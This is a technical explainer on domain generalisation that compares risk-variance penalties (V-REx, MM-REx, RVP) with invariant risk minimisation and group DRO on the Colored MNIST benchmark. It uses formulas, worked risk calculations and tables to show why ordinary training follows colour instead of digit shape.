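# Risk-variance penalties and invariant risk minimisation: how REx and IRM compare on Colored MNIST

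## What problem does Colored MNIST pose?

Domain generalisation means training a model on data from several sources so that it works on data from a new one. Each source is called a *domain* and has its own distribution over inputs and labels. One hospital's scans could form a domain, as could one country's road photographs. The model gets no examples from the test domain before testing, labelled or unlabelled. Colored MNIST is a small artificial image task for this setting. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to test a training penalty they called IRM, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) tested a rival penalty, REx, on the same task. Both penalties are meant to stop a model from relying on features whose link to the label changes from domain to domain.

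In the usual illustration, a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels stand on sand. The network can reach a low training error by sorting green pictures from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow standing on sand. The background is a *spurious feature* because its relation to the label differs between domains. If the photographs came from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other, that difference would show that the background is unreliable, while the animal's shape would predict the label equally well in both. A predictor that uses only such stable relations is an *invariant predictor*.

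In the cow example, though, shape predicts the label perfectly, as Arjovsky (2019) points out in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*. With unlimited photographs, ordinary training would therefore learn to rely on shape. Networks rely on the grass because data are finite and a green texture is easier to fit than an outline. More images would not help in Colored MNIST, because the spurious feature, color, predicts the label better than shape does in the training domains.

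### Risk, and two kinds of shift

A model f has a *risk* in each domain e, which is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

X is the input, Y is the label, ℓ is the loss function, and the expectation is taken over the distribution of domain e alone. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools the examples from all the training domains and minimises their average loss. If the domains are equally large, this is the same as minimising the unweighted average of the training risks.

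The common measure of performance on an unseen test domain is the worst-case risk, the largest R_e(f) over a set of domains wide enough to include any that might occur. Arjovsky concedes that an inherently noisy domain can dominate this maximum and hide differences between two models on the other domains. Colored MNIST has the same amount of label noise in every domain, so this problem does little harm here, though it matters more on other tasks.

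Domains can differ in two respects, because a joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X). *Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) describes it in terms of mechanisms, where the process that generates inputs changes but the process that turns an input into a label does not. A model that has learned P(Y|X) correctly for every possible input remains optimal under such a change. *Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X). The best prediction for the same input then differs between domains, so no single model that uses the whole input can be optimal in all of them.

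### The recipe

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turn it into a two-class problem with colour added:

1. Give each image a shape class s, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Make the label y by flipping s with probability 0.25. This probability is the label noise, α.
3. Make a colour code z by flipping y with probability p_e, the colour flip rate of the domain: 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain.
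4. Colour the digit red if z = 1 and green if z = 0.

A handwritten 7, for example, has shape class 1, and its label is 1 with probability 0.75. If the label is 1, the digit is red with probability 0.8 in the first training domain, 0.9 in the second, and 0.1 in the test domain.

The colour depends on the label after the random flips in step 2, so when the 7 ends up with the label 0, its colour tends to match that label. Colour therefore carries information about the flips that the digit's shape does not.

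Researchers still use the recipe. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also rotates the digits by an angle that varies between domains, and keeps the noise at 0.25. Later papers often name the three original domains +80%, +90% and −90%, as *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) does. In the −90% domain, colour contradicts the label in 90% of images.

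The accuracies follow directly from the flip rates. A rule that reads only the colour is right with probability 1 − p_e. A rule that reads only the shape, and reads it perfectly, is right with probability 1 − α. The table also gives a third quantity, on which ERM's choice turns: among images whose colour and shape point to different labels, how often the label agrees with the colour. (The figures treat the two shape classes as equally common, which is very nearly true of MNIST, and the two training domains as equally large.)

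| | First training domain (p_e = 0.2) | Second training domain (p_e = 0.1) | Both pooled (0.15) | Test domain (p_e = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of colour alone | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Accuracy of shape alone | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Label agrees with colour when colour and shape conflict | 57% | 75% | 65% | 4% |

The bottom row shows P(Y|X) changing. A red digit from 0 to 4 probably has the label 1 in either training domain and almost certainly has the label 0 at test. The input distribution also changes a little, because colour and shape match in 65% and 70% of images in the two training domains and in 30% of test images. But the distribution of each feature on its own stays the same. In every domain, about half the digits are red and about half are 5 or above.

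### Why ERM follows colour

One might expect a network that sees both features to combine them and beat either one. On these numbers it cannot, at least in accuracy. Given the label, colour and shape err independently. When they conflict, the odds that colour is the correct one are

α(1 − p_e) : (1 − α)p_e

and these odds favour colour exactly when p_e is smaller than α. With α at 0.25 and flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the best decision in every conflict is to go with the colour. When the two features agree there is nothing to decide. So the most accurate classifier on the training domains gives the same answers as one that never looks at the digit. Shape affects only its confidence, which on the pooled data is about 94% when the features agree and 65% when they conflict.

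The task therefore depends on the label noise. *Learning Robust Models Using The Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2020) calls the noise deliberate, and the odds above show why it is needed. With α at 0.05, shape would be right 95% of the time, and when shape and colour disagreed, shape would more often be right in both training domains. ERM with enough data would then classify by shape without any penalty. Any result on Colored MNIST concerns the case where the invariant feature is noisier than the spurious one. The construction gives no evidence of how common that case is outside the laboratory.

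Predicting the label from colour is right only 10% of the time on the test set, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Networks trained with ERM also scored well below chance on this set.

### The 75% ceiling

Arjovsky and colleagues define invariance through a representation Φ, which can be any function of the input that a classifier uses to make its prediction. Φ supports an invariant predictor if the expected label given Φ(X) is the same in every domain. Shape meets this condition because the probability that the label is 1 given a digit of 5 or above is always 0.75. Colour does not, because the probability that the label is 1 given a red digit is 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 in the three domains. A useful invariant predictor must therefore rely on shape. Since the flips in step 2 are independent of the image, even a classifier that recognises every digit correctly gets a quarter of the labels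 wrong.

The shape rule's worst-case accuracy of 75% is also the best possible when the test domains include every flip rate from 0 to 1. One of these domains has p_e = 0.5, where colour is independent of the label and only shape is informative. No model can exceed 75% in that domain, so none can guarantee more across all of them.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes 75% as the best possible result on the dataset. This is slightly imprecise, because 75% is the highest accuracy a model can guarantee, and a model that uses colour can exceed it in a particular domain. The colour rule scores 90% in the second training domain, and the reverse rule, red for 0 and green for 1, would score 90% at test. A test accuracy well above 75% would therefore be suspicious, because the model would have to be using the reverse rule, which it could not have learned from the training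 domains.

An invariant model is not necessarily accurate. A model that ignores the image and always answers 1 is perfectly invariant but right only half the time. Any workable method must therefore also require low risk, and it must accept some loss of accuracy in the training domains. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) describes this trade-off. The shape rule is 5 points less accurate than the colour rule in the first training domain and 15 points less accurate in the second, but it keeps its 75% accuracy at test.

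### What pooling throws away

The only sign in the training data that colour is unstable is that it agrees with the label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other. ERM doesn't use this difference because it pools the domains. In the pooled data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, and two domains that both had a flip rate of 0.15 would give exactly the same distribution, even though colour might then be a stable feature. No amount of pooled data can distinguish the two cases, because pooling removes the domain labels.

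Arjovsky and colleagues note that the original MNIST handwriting came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of the popular version shuffled it so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. They remark that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us."

Keeping the domain labels reveals that colour's accuracy differs between the training domains, at 80% and 90%, but this doesn't imply that it will be 10% in the test domain. If the test domain had a flip rate of 0.15, colour would beat shape by ten points and the invariant predictor would be the wrong choice. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* explicitly states the required assumption that the variation between training domains is representative of later variation, although the later shifts may be much larger. Colored MNIST satisfies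 this assumption by design.

### Why group DRO does not solve it

An obvious way to reduce risk on the worst domain is to train for it directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or *group DRO*, does this by minimising the largest of the training risks instead of their average. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) derives it from a set of possible test distributions that contains every mixture of the training groups. A weighted average of the groups' risks never exceeds the largest of them, so the mixture with the highest risk is always a single group.

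On Colored MNIST, with the two training domains as the groups, the colour rule has error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, while the shape rule has an error rate of 0.25 in both. Group DRO therefore selects the colour rule, because its worst error rate is lower.

The result is similar with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. The best possible predictor for the first training domain has a risk of about 0.415 there and about 0.308 in the second domain, while using shape alone gives 0.562 in each. No model can have a lower risk in the first domain, so none can have a lower maximum risk, and this predictor is the group DRO solution. Group DRO therefore in effect trains on the harder domain and disregards the easier one. When colour and shape conflict, it gives the label indicated by colour a probability of 57%, compared with 65% for ERM. Both probabilities are above half, so in this idealised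 calculation the two methods classify every image the same way. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a minimiser of the worst training risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks with no negative weights, which is the ERM objective with the domains in different proportions.

Jalaldoust and colleagues checked this on trained networks by searching for the most damaging change in colouring. They estimated a worst-case error of about 0.95 for ERM and 0.90 for group DRO, compared with 0.25 for a classifier trained on greyscale images.

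Group DRO does work on problems much like this one, because of how the groups are chosen. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where each group was a combination of bird type and background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land, and a model that relies on background fails on that group. With a strong penalty on the network's weights, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 21.3% to 84.6%. The same approach would solve Colored MNIST if the images were split into four groups by colour and label. The colour rule would then be wrong on every image in two of the groups, while the shape rule would be wrong on a quarter of the images in each group. But making that split requires knowing that colour is the misleading feature. Colored MNIST as posed groups the training images only by domain,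 and colour helps predict the label in both domains.

Mixing the two training domains in any proportion gives a flip rate between 0.1 and 0.2. Arjovsky describes the difficulty as one of interpolation versus extrapolation, because robust training covers the space between the training domains and the test domain lies outside it. Reaching the test domain's flip rate of 0.9 requires a weight of 8 on the first training domain and −7 on the second. Since the distribution of images and labels is linear in the flip rate, applying the same weights to the training risks gives the test risk. This is 8 × 0.25 − 7 × 0.25 = 0.25 for a classifier that uses only shape, and 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9 for one that uses only colour.

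## How does penalising the variance of risks push a model off colour?

A model that relies on colour has a lower risk in the second training domain than in the first, while a model that relies on shape has the same risk in both. REx, short for Risk Extrapolation, makes this difference part of the training loss. Its usual form, *V-REx*, adds the variance of the training risks to their sum:

R_1(f) + … + R_m(f) + β · Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f))

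m is the number of training domains and β is the penalty weight. Setting β to 0 gives ERM, and a very large β makes equalising the risks matter more than lowering them. With two domains, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their risks, (R_1 − R_2)²/4.

A training step takes a batch of images from each domain and runs the same network on all of them. The average loss within each batch estimates that domain's risk. The program computes the variance of these estimates, multiplies it by β and adds the sum of the risks. It then backpropagates through this total to find how each of the network's weights affects it. V-REx uses the same information as ERM, plus the domain each image came from. The penalty needs only one number per domain, so it works with any loss function. Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, used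 the same formula in a regression task to predict the strain energy of stretched blocks of material.

### A colour-only predictor

Suppose a model ignores shape and gives a probability of 0.85 to the label that matches the colour, which is the right confidence for the pooled data. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. The loss is therefore −ln 0.85 ≈ 0.163 when colour agrees with the label and −ln 0.15 ≈ 1.897 when it disagrees. Disagreement has probability p_e, so

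R_e ≈ 0.163 + 1.735 p_e

The table compares this model with one that uses only shape, at the correct confidence of 0.75.

| | Risk at p_e = 0.1 | Risk at p_e = 0.2 | Risk at test (p_e = 0.9) | Variance of training risks | Penalty at β = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 0.336 | 0.509 | 1.724 | 0.0075 | 75 |
| Shape alone | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, a model that relies on colour has a lower total training risk than one that relies on shape (0.845 against 1.125). At β = 10,000, the penalty raises the colour model's total to about 76, far above the shape model's.

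A colour-only model could avoid most of the penalty by becoming less confident. The best one at β = 10,000 has a confidence of only 50.35%, which shrinks the gap between its risks to about 0.0014. But its total is then 1.381, still worse than shape's 1.125. Accuracy depends only on which label has the higher probability, so this model still classifies every image by colour and would score 10% at test. Nearly equal risks are therefore not enough to stop a model from following colour. Shape must also have the lower sum of risks.

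In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) trained networks to keep the two training risks nearly equal while their common level rose far above its minimum. The networks' predictions did not depend on the digits. The network saved after 100 passes through the data classified images by colour, and the one saved after 200 passes used the reverse rule.

### Why two equal risks fix all the others

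Plotted against the flip rate, the risk of any fixed model is a straight line, which is why weights of 8 and −7 on the training risks give the test risk. Put another way, the test risk is the risk in the first domain plus seven times the gap:

0.509 + 7 × 0.1735 ≈ 1.724

This matches the value in the table, although the calculation uses only training risks. If the two training risks are equal, the line is flat and the model has the same risk at every flip rate from 0 to 1. "Extrapolation" in the method's name refers to extending the risks this way beyond the range of the training domains.

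The flat line also shows why the shape-only model has the lowest risk of all models with equal training risks. Any such model has the same risk at a flip rate of 0.5 as it has in training. Only shape is informative at 0.5, and no model can have a risk below 0.562 there, so an equal-risk model's training risks cannot be below 0.562 either. The shape-only model reaches that value. As β grows, the ideal V-REx solution approaches the shape-only model.

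This argument assumes that the domains differ only in their colour flip rate. If the label noise also differed between them, even a perfect shape classifier would have unequal risks, and V-REx would penalise it.

### What the gradient does to the easier domain

The gradient of the V-REx objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual risks. The weight on domain e is

1 + (2β/m)(R_e − R̄)

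where R̄ is the average training risk. For two domains with a gap of g, the harder domain has weight 1 + βg/2 and the easier one has weight 1 − βg/2. The second weight is negative whenever the gap exceeds 2/β, which is 0.0002 at β = 10,000. Gradient descent then lowers the risk in the harder domain and pushes the risk in the easier domain up.

For the colour-only model above, the weights are about 868 and −866. They nearly cancel, leaving a remainder that depends on how the domains differ. Images where colour and label agree have a combined weight of 868 × 0.8 − 866 × 0.9, or about −85, and images where they disagree have a combined weight of about +87. The step therefore raises the loss where colour is right and lowers it where colour is wrong, which reduces the model's confidence in colour. Shape has the same relation to the label in both domains, so for a model that uses only shape, the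 large weights cancel and leave the ordinary ERM gradient.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) describes the negative weight as gradient ascent, a kind of "unlearning", and notes that the better-performing models tend to use penalty weights above 100. It also hypothesises a second benefit, that later ascent steps could undo the memorisation of individual training images, because memorising them lowers the risk only in the domain they came from and so pushes that domain's risk below the average.

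Low risk and equal risk conflict because improving the best domain widens the spread. On Colored MNIST, the ideal ERM model, which uses both colour and shape, has risks of 0.423 and 0.286 in the two training domains. Using shape alone raises both to 0.562, with the larger increase in the easier domain. The shape-only model has the lower test risk only if the test domain is far enough from the training domains, at a flip rate above about 0.30. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes the same trade-off in general terms, with low training risk mattering more than similar risks when changes between domains are small, and less when they are large.

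### The risk plane

How large does β have to be? This has an exact answer for an ideal model that can give any probability to each combination of colour and shape. At the V-REx solution, the two weights 1 + βg/2 and 1 − βg/2 produce the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as training on a single domain with a flip rate of

0.15 + 0.025 βg

where g is the gap that remains. The ideal V-REx solution is therefore the best possible predictor for this *effective flip rate*, which rises from 0.15 at β = 0 towards 0.5 as β grows.

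| β | Effective flip rate | Risk at p_e = 0.1 | Risk at p_e = 0.2 | Risk at p_e = 0.9 | Answer when colour and shape conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.15 | 0.286 | 0.423 | 1.381 | colour |
| 19 | 0.20 | 0.308 | 0.415 | 1.169 | colour |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.376 | 0.438 | 0.874 | shape |
| 10,000 | 0.495 | 0.557 | 0.558 | 0.568 | shape |

When colour and shape conflict, the model's prediction switches from following colour to following shape once the effective flip rate exceeds the label noise of 0.25, at a β of about 47. Test accuracy then jumps from 10% to 75%, although the test risk is still far above its minimum. The row for β = 19 is the group DRO solution.

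*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* plots the same flattening for three trained networks, showing their accuracy and risk on domains with different links between colour and label. The networks were trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) with β at 0, 100 and 10,000. A straight line through the two training risks accurately predicted the risks in the other domains. This line, which the paper calls the "risk plane", became flatter as β rose. With a larger penalty, the network did worse on domains close to the training ones and better on domains where colour contradicted the label.

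Of the three networks, the one trained at β = 100 had the lowest worst-case training risk, so group DRO would select it over the one trained at 10,000. In the ideal calculation, the worst-case training risk is lowest at a smaller β, near 19, so real networks evidently depart from the ideal. In both cases, choosing by worst-case training risk gives a β well below the one needed to flatten the line.

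### From group DRO to MM-REx

V-REx is the simpler of two forms of REx. The other, *MM-REx*, extends group DRO directly. Group DRO allows no negative weights on the training risks. MM-REx keeps the total at 1 but lets each weight q_e fall as low as −b, where b is a setting that controls how far to extrapolate. It then minimises the largest weighted sum:

max Σ q_e R_e(f), subject to Σ q_e = 1 and every q_e ≥ −b

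The maximum is easy to find. Start by giving all m domains the lowest allowed weight, −b. The total is then −mb, which leaves 1 + mb to distribute. Adding all of it to the domain with the highest risk increases the sum the most. The objective is therefore

(1 + mb) · max R_e(f) − b · Σ R_e(f)

Setting b to 0 gives group DRO. At b = −1/m, every weight must be 1/m, which gives ERM. Increasing b penalises differences between the risks more heavily.

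With two domains, the MM-REx formula simplifies to the average risk plus (b + ½)|R_1 − R_2|, so MM-REx penalises the absolute gap between the risks, while V-REx penalises the squared gap. With three or more domains, MM-REx no longer matches a penalty on absolute differences. It gives the same weight to every domain except the worst, while a penalty on all pairwise differences gives each domain a weight that depends on its rank.

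On Colored MNIST, any b of 3 or more makes the shape-only model the ideal solution for MM-REx, even though reproducing the test domain requires b = 7, with weights 8 and −7. The weights 4 and −3 correspond to a flip rate of 0.5, where every model has a risk of at least 0.562. When b is at least 3, MM-REx takes its maximum over a set that includes these weights, so its objective cannot fall below 0.562, and the shape-only model achieves exactly that value.

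Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, criticise this notion of extrapolation. The worst weights always put all the spare weight on a single domain, so MM-REx, like group DRO, only compares m fixed combinations of the risks, one per domain. They argue that this fails to capture the intuition that extrapolating should be fundamentally harder than interpolating. They study a version of the problem in which new weightings arrive each round and the learner updates its model in response. They prove that generalising well over all the extrapolated weightings is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. This is partly because subtracting one domain's loss from another's can create many local minima, even if each loss has only one. Colored MNIST is an easy case because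 it has two domains and a single varying feature.

### Negative probabilities

A weighted sum of risks is also the risk under the same weighted sum of the domains' distributions. If a weight is negative, that sum of distributions may not be a valid probability distribution. On Colored MNIST, the weights 8 and −7 give a valid one, that of the test domain. With weights of 11 and −10, colour would agree with the label with probability 11 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.9 = −0.2 and disagree with probability 1.2. These values add up to 1, but they don't form a valid distribution because one is negative.

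*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* interprets a negative probability as a positive probability of the same example with the sign of its loss reversed. The two are equivalent because reversing the signs of both the probability and the loss leaves their product unchanged. With the loss reversed, training rewards the model for doing badly on those examples.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but neither form of REx lets a model reduce its objective forever by making confident mistakes on examples from negatively weighted domains. The MM-REx objective is never lower than the average training risk, because equal weights are always among the allowed choices. In V-REx, the squared penalty outgrows the linear gain from raising one domain's risk. Confident mistakes that affect one domain more than another widen the gap between their risks and so increase the objective. The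 negative weights therefore discourage overconfidence in features whose link to the label varies between domains.

### Why V-REx trains more smoothly, and what it leaves behind

The gradient of MM-REx changes abruptly where the two risks are equal. With b = 3, the domain with the higher risk has weight 4 and the other has weight −3, so the weights swap when the order of the risks changes. Training drives the risks together, so it spends much of its time near this switch. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that the highest-risk domain then changed rapidly between iterations, and that the average risk could fall only gradually. In V-REx, the weights approach each other smoothly as the gap between the risks closes. The paper found V-REx slightly more stable and used it for most experiments. V-REx's results also varied less than those of MM-REx on versions of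 Colored MNIST with added covariate shift.

V-REx's smooth, squared penalty becomes very weak near zero, so it never quite closes the gap at a finite β. In the ideal calculation, the remaining gap is roughly 14/β for large β, while MM-REx closes it completely once b reaches 3.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, found the same pattern in a more general model. They treated a feature's influence on the prediction as the product of two trained weights and used the mathematics of phase transitions to study what happens when that influence is small. The difference in risk between domains is then roughly proportional to the product, so the V-REx penalty, which squares that difference, is fourth-order in the weights. Such a penalty shrinks the feature's influence but leaves some at any finite strength, whereas a second-order penalty can reduce it to exactly zero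 at a finite strength.

Their experiments on small artificial tasks were consistent with this. As the penalty weight rose, V-REx gradually reduced the networks' reliance on a shortcut, while group DRO levelled off with some reliance left. Whether the remaining reliance matters depends on the task. On Colored MNIST, an ideal model with β at 10,000 would still use colour to adjust its confidence, but it would classify every image by shape.

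Raising β indefinitely is not a good remedy, because training uses risks estimated from finite samples. Even a perfect shape classifier would have slightly different average losses on two such samples. With 25,000 images in each domain, the typical difference would be about 0.004, three times the gap that an ideal model would keep at β = 10,000. At that point the penalty acts largely on sampling noise. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they cut the samples per domain from 8,192 to 256, which made the penalties damage the stable features at lower strengths. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) analyses the extreme case of one sample per domain and gives conditions under which REx has at least a 1/4 probability of failing to identify the invariant feature.

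### Standard deviation in place of variance

Xie and colleagues object that V-REx does not follow from the idea of risk extrapolation. Its authors derived MM-REx by enlarging the set of weights in group DRO, then replaced it with a variance penalty because that worked well in practice. Xie and colleagues argue that this leaves V-REx without a theoretical justification, and that the name doesn't suit it. Their alternative, *Risk Variance Penalization* (RVP), uses the standard deviation of the risks:

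average risk + κ · √Var(R_1, …, R_m)

The square root comes from a different choice of allowed weights. MM-REx limits how negative each weight can be. RVP instead allows any weights that add up to 1 and lie within a fixed distance of equal weighting. The largest weighted sum over that set is exactly the average risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and κ is proportional to the allowed distance. Unlike β, κ therefore directly measures the size of the set of weightings the model must be robust to.

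Xie and colleagues call RVP equivalent to MM-REx. With two domains, the objectives are identical when κ equals 1 + 2b, because the standard deviation of the risks is half the absolute gap between them. With more domains, Xie and colleagues prove only that some κ makes the objectives equal for a given model and dataset. This κ depends on the risks, and is twice as large for risks of 0, 0 and 1 as for risks of 0, 1 and 1. The two methods can therefore rank models differently.

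V-REx needs a very large β because the variance of two nearly equal risks is so small. On the ideal Colored MNIST problem, V-REx with β = 10,000 has the same solution as RVP with κ at about 6.9. RVP removes colour completely at κ = 7, but its gradient, like that of MM-REx, changes abruptly where the risks are equal.

To set κ, Xie and colleagues assume that the training domains are a random sample from a larger population. With enough training domains, the RVP objective is an upper confidence bound on the population's average risk. κ is then the normal quantile for the chosen confidence level, divided by √m. For example, a quantile of 1.96 and m = 3 training domains give a κ of about 1.13.

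They tried this value on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles and recorded the accuracy on the worst of the four. Averaged over the four choices of training styles, RVP reached 87.0%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO and 86.2% for ERM. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and each figure is the best accuracy reached at any point in training. A κ of 100 reduced the average to 83.5%. On VLCS, another set of photographs from four sources, RVP had no consistent advantage over ERM.

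The rule would fail on standard Colored MNIST. For two domains it gives a κ of 1.39, which corresponds to an effective flip rate of 0.22. This is below the label noise of 0.25, so the ideal model would still classify by colour. The rule protects against an unlucky sample of domains from one population, but the test domain in Colored MNIST is far from anything one would expect from the training domains. In their own Colored MNIST experiments, Xie and colleagues reported the best accuracy reached within 500 epochs, because the results depended heavily on the penalty weight and other settings. By that measure, RVP, V-REx and IRM remained accurate across nine flip rates from 0.1 to 0.9, unlike ERM and group DRO.

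## What does the IRM penalty ask for instead?

V-REx penalizes differences in the model's risk between domains. The Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) penalty instead depends on whether the same way of turning the model's features into a prediction is best in every domain. If it is, IRM allows the risks to differ.

### One classifier for every domain

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network, w could be the last layer and Φ everything before it. Arjovsky and colleagues state the principle as a problem with two levels:

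minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to w minimising R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training domain e

The inner level requires w to be the best classifier for these features in each domain separately. The outer level picks the pair of features and classifier with the lowest total risk among those that meet this requirement.

With squared loss or cross-entropy, the best prediction from a set of features is the average label given those features, E[Y|Φ(X)]. One classifier can be optimal in every domain only if these averages are the same across domains, which in Colored MNIST is true for shape but not for colour. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and find that only two predictors meet the constraint, one that uses shape alone and one that ignores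 the input. Minimising risk at the outer level then selects the shape predictor, which has the lower risk.

The averages have to agree only for feature values that occur in more than one domain. Suppose each hospital prints its name in the corner of its scans, and Φ keeps the name. Then no feature value occurs in more than one hospital, so the constraint holds whatever else Φ keeps.

Arjovsky and colleagues' own example is a regression in which X1 is a cause of Y, and X2 is a noisy measurement of Y:

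X1 = noise with variance σ²
Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²
X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

The two training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Least squares gives these coefficients:

| Features used | First domain (σ² = 10) | Second domain (σ² = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 |
| X2 alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X1 is the same in both domains. The rule Ŷ = X1 also keeps working if the measurement breaks, for example if X2 always reads a million.

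In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-wrote the original IRM paper, extends this idea beyond classifiers. He argues that invariance across environments is a better guide to whether a statement is true than its probability under a single distribution. He adds that a model of the true process may have a higher training error than one that exploits spurious correlations. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that relies on shape has a higher training error than one that relies on colour.

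### From a constraint to a penalty

The two-level problem is hard to solve because every change to Φ changes the best classifier in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty, λ · D(w, Φ, e), where D measures how far w is from optimal in domain e. At any finite λ, a less invariant model can now have a lower total loss if its risk is low enough.

This looseness helps with finite samples, because chance differences between domains can leave no useful predictor that is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling error in three two-bit domains, with colour flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, by shifting the flip rates and label noise by at most half a percentage point. When they applied the constraint strictly to linear classifiers, the solution became a predictor that always outputs zero.

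How should D measure the failure to be optimal? For squared loss and a linear w, the best classifier in each domain has a formula:

w_e = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY]

The squared distance between w and w_e works badly as D, though it is the obvious choice. Suppose the features in the regression example are X1 and c·X2, where c sets how strongly the representation includes the measurement X2, and w = (1, 0), which ignores the second feature. This w is optimal at c = 0. When c is tiny but nonzero, the best classifier uses X2 and compensates for the small c with a huge coefficient, 0.909/c in the first domain.

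Multiplying through by E[ΦΦᵀ] removes the matrix inverse that causes the trouble. The result is the violation of the *normal equations*, which hold when the prediction error multiplied by any feature averages to zero:

D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²

The table compares the two measures in the first domain.

| | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the best classifier | 0 | 83.5 | 1.65 | 0.83 |
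| Violation of the normal equations | 0 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

The distance jumps as soon as X2 enters the representation, then falls as c grows, so gradient descent on it would push c away from zero and make the model rely more on X2. The violation is 100c², which is smooth and lowest at the invariant solution, c = 0.

However, the new measure depends on the scale of the features. Halving Φ and doubling w leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the violation to a quarter, so a model could shrink its penalty towards zero without becoming more invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w in advance. The same predictors remain available because any invertible change to w can be made in Φ instead.

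They then reduce w to a single number. For linear models they prove that a predictor with coefficients v can be split into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every domain exactly when

v · ∇R_e(v) = 0 for every e

In other words, rescaling v slightly has no first-order effect on the risk in any domain. A model with one output and a fixed multiplier of 1 is therefore enough to test for this kind of invariance. In the regression example, each domain's condition traces an ellipse in the plane of the two coefficients. The ellipses meet only at (1, 0), which is the rule Ŷ = X1, and at (0, 0), which always predicts zero. Because the acceptable solutions are separate points, the problem is non-convex, and the result of training can depend on where it starts.

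### The penalty in practice

For squared loss, the violation is proportional to the squared derivative of the risk with respect to the multiplier. That derivative exists for other losses too, which gives the practical version of the method, *IRMv1*:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Φ is now the whole model, and w is a single dummy multiplier, fixed at 1, that applies to all its outputs. The derivative shows whether scaling the outputs up or down would reduce the loss in this domain. If either would, the penalty is positive.

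In two-class problems the output is usually a logit, the log of the odds that the label is 1, so a multiplier above 1 makes every prediction more confident. A colour-only model with a confidence of 85% is too confident in the first training domain of Colored MNIST, where colour is right 80% of the time, and not confident enough in the second, where it is right 90% of the time. It is therefore penalised in both domains, while a shape-only model with a confidence of 75% is penalised in neither.

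Training estimates the squared derivative from batches of examples. Squaring the estimate from a single batch gives a result that is too high on average by the variance of the estimate, so the penalty would partly measure sampling noise. Arjovsky and colleagues instead estimate the derivative on two separate batches from the same domain and multiply the results. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so the product is correct on average, although it can be negative in a particular step. Their sample program shuffles a domain's examples and uses the even-numbered and odd-numbered ones as the two batches. Because the penalty already contains a derivative, training has to differentiate twice, which V-REx does not require.

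IRMv1 is still in use. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies its gradient penalty to text classification, and stresses that the penalty depends on spurious correlations varying between the training domains. If they don't vary, the penalty can't detect them.

### What a single multiplier misses

The original principle compares w with every possible function of the features, while IRMv1 compares it only with other multipliers, which is a much weaker test. For a fully invariant predictor, the average label at each output value must be the same in every domain. IRMv1 imposes one condition per domain, averaged over all inputs, so overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others.

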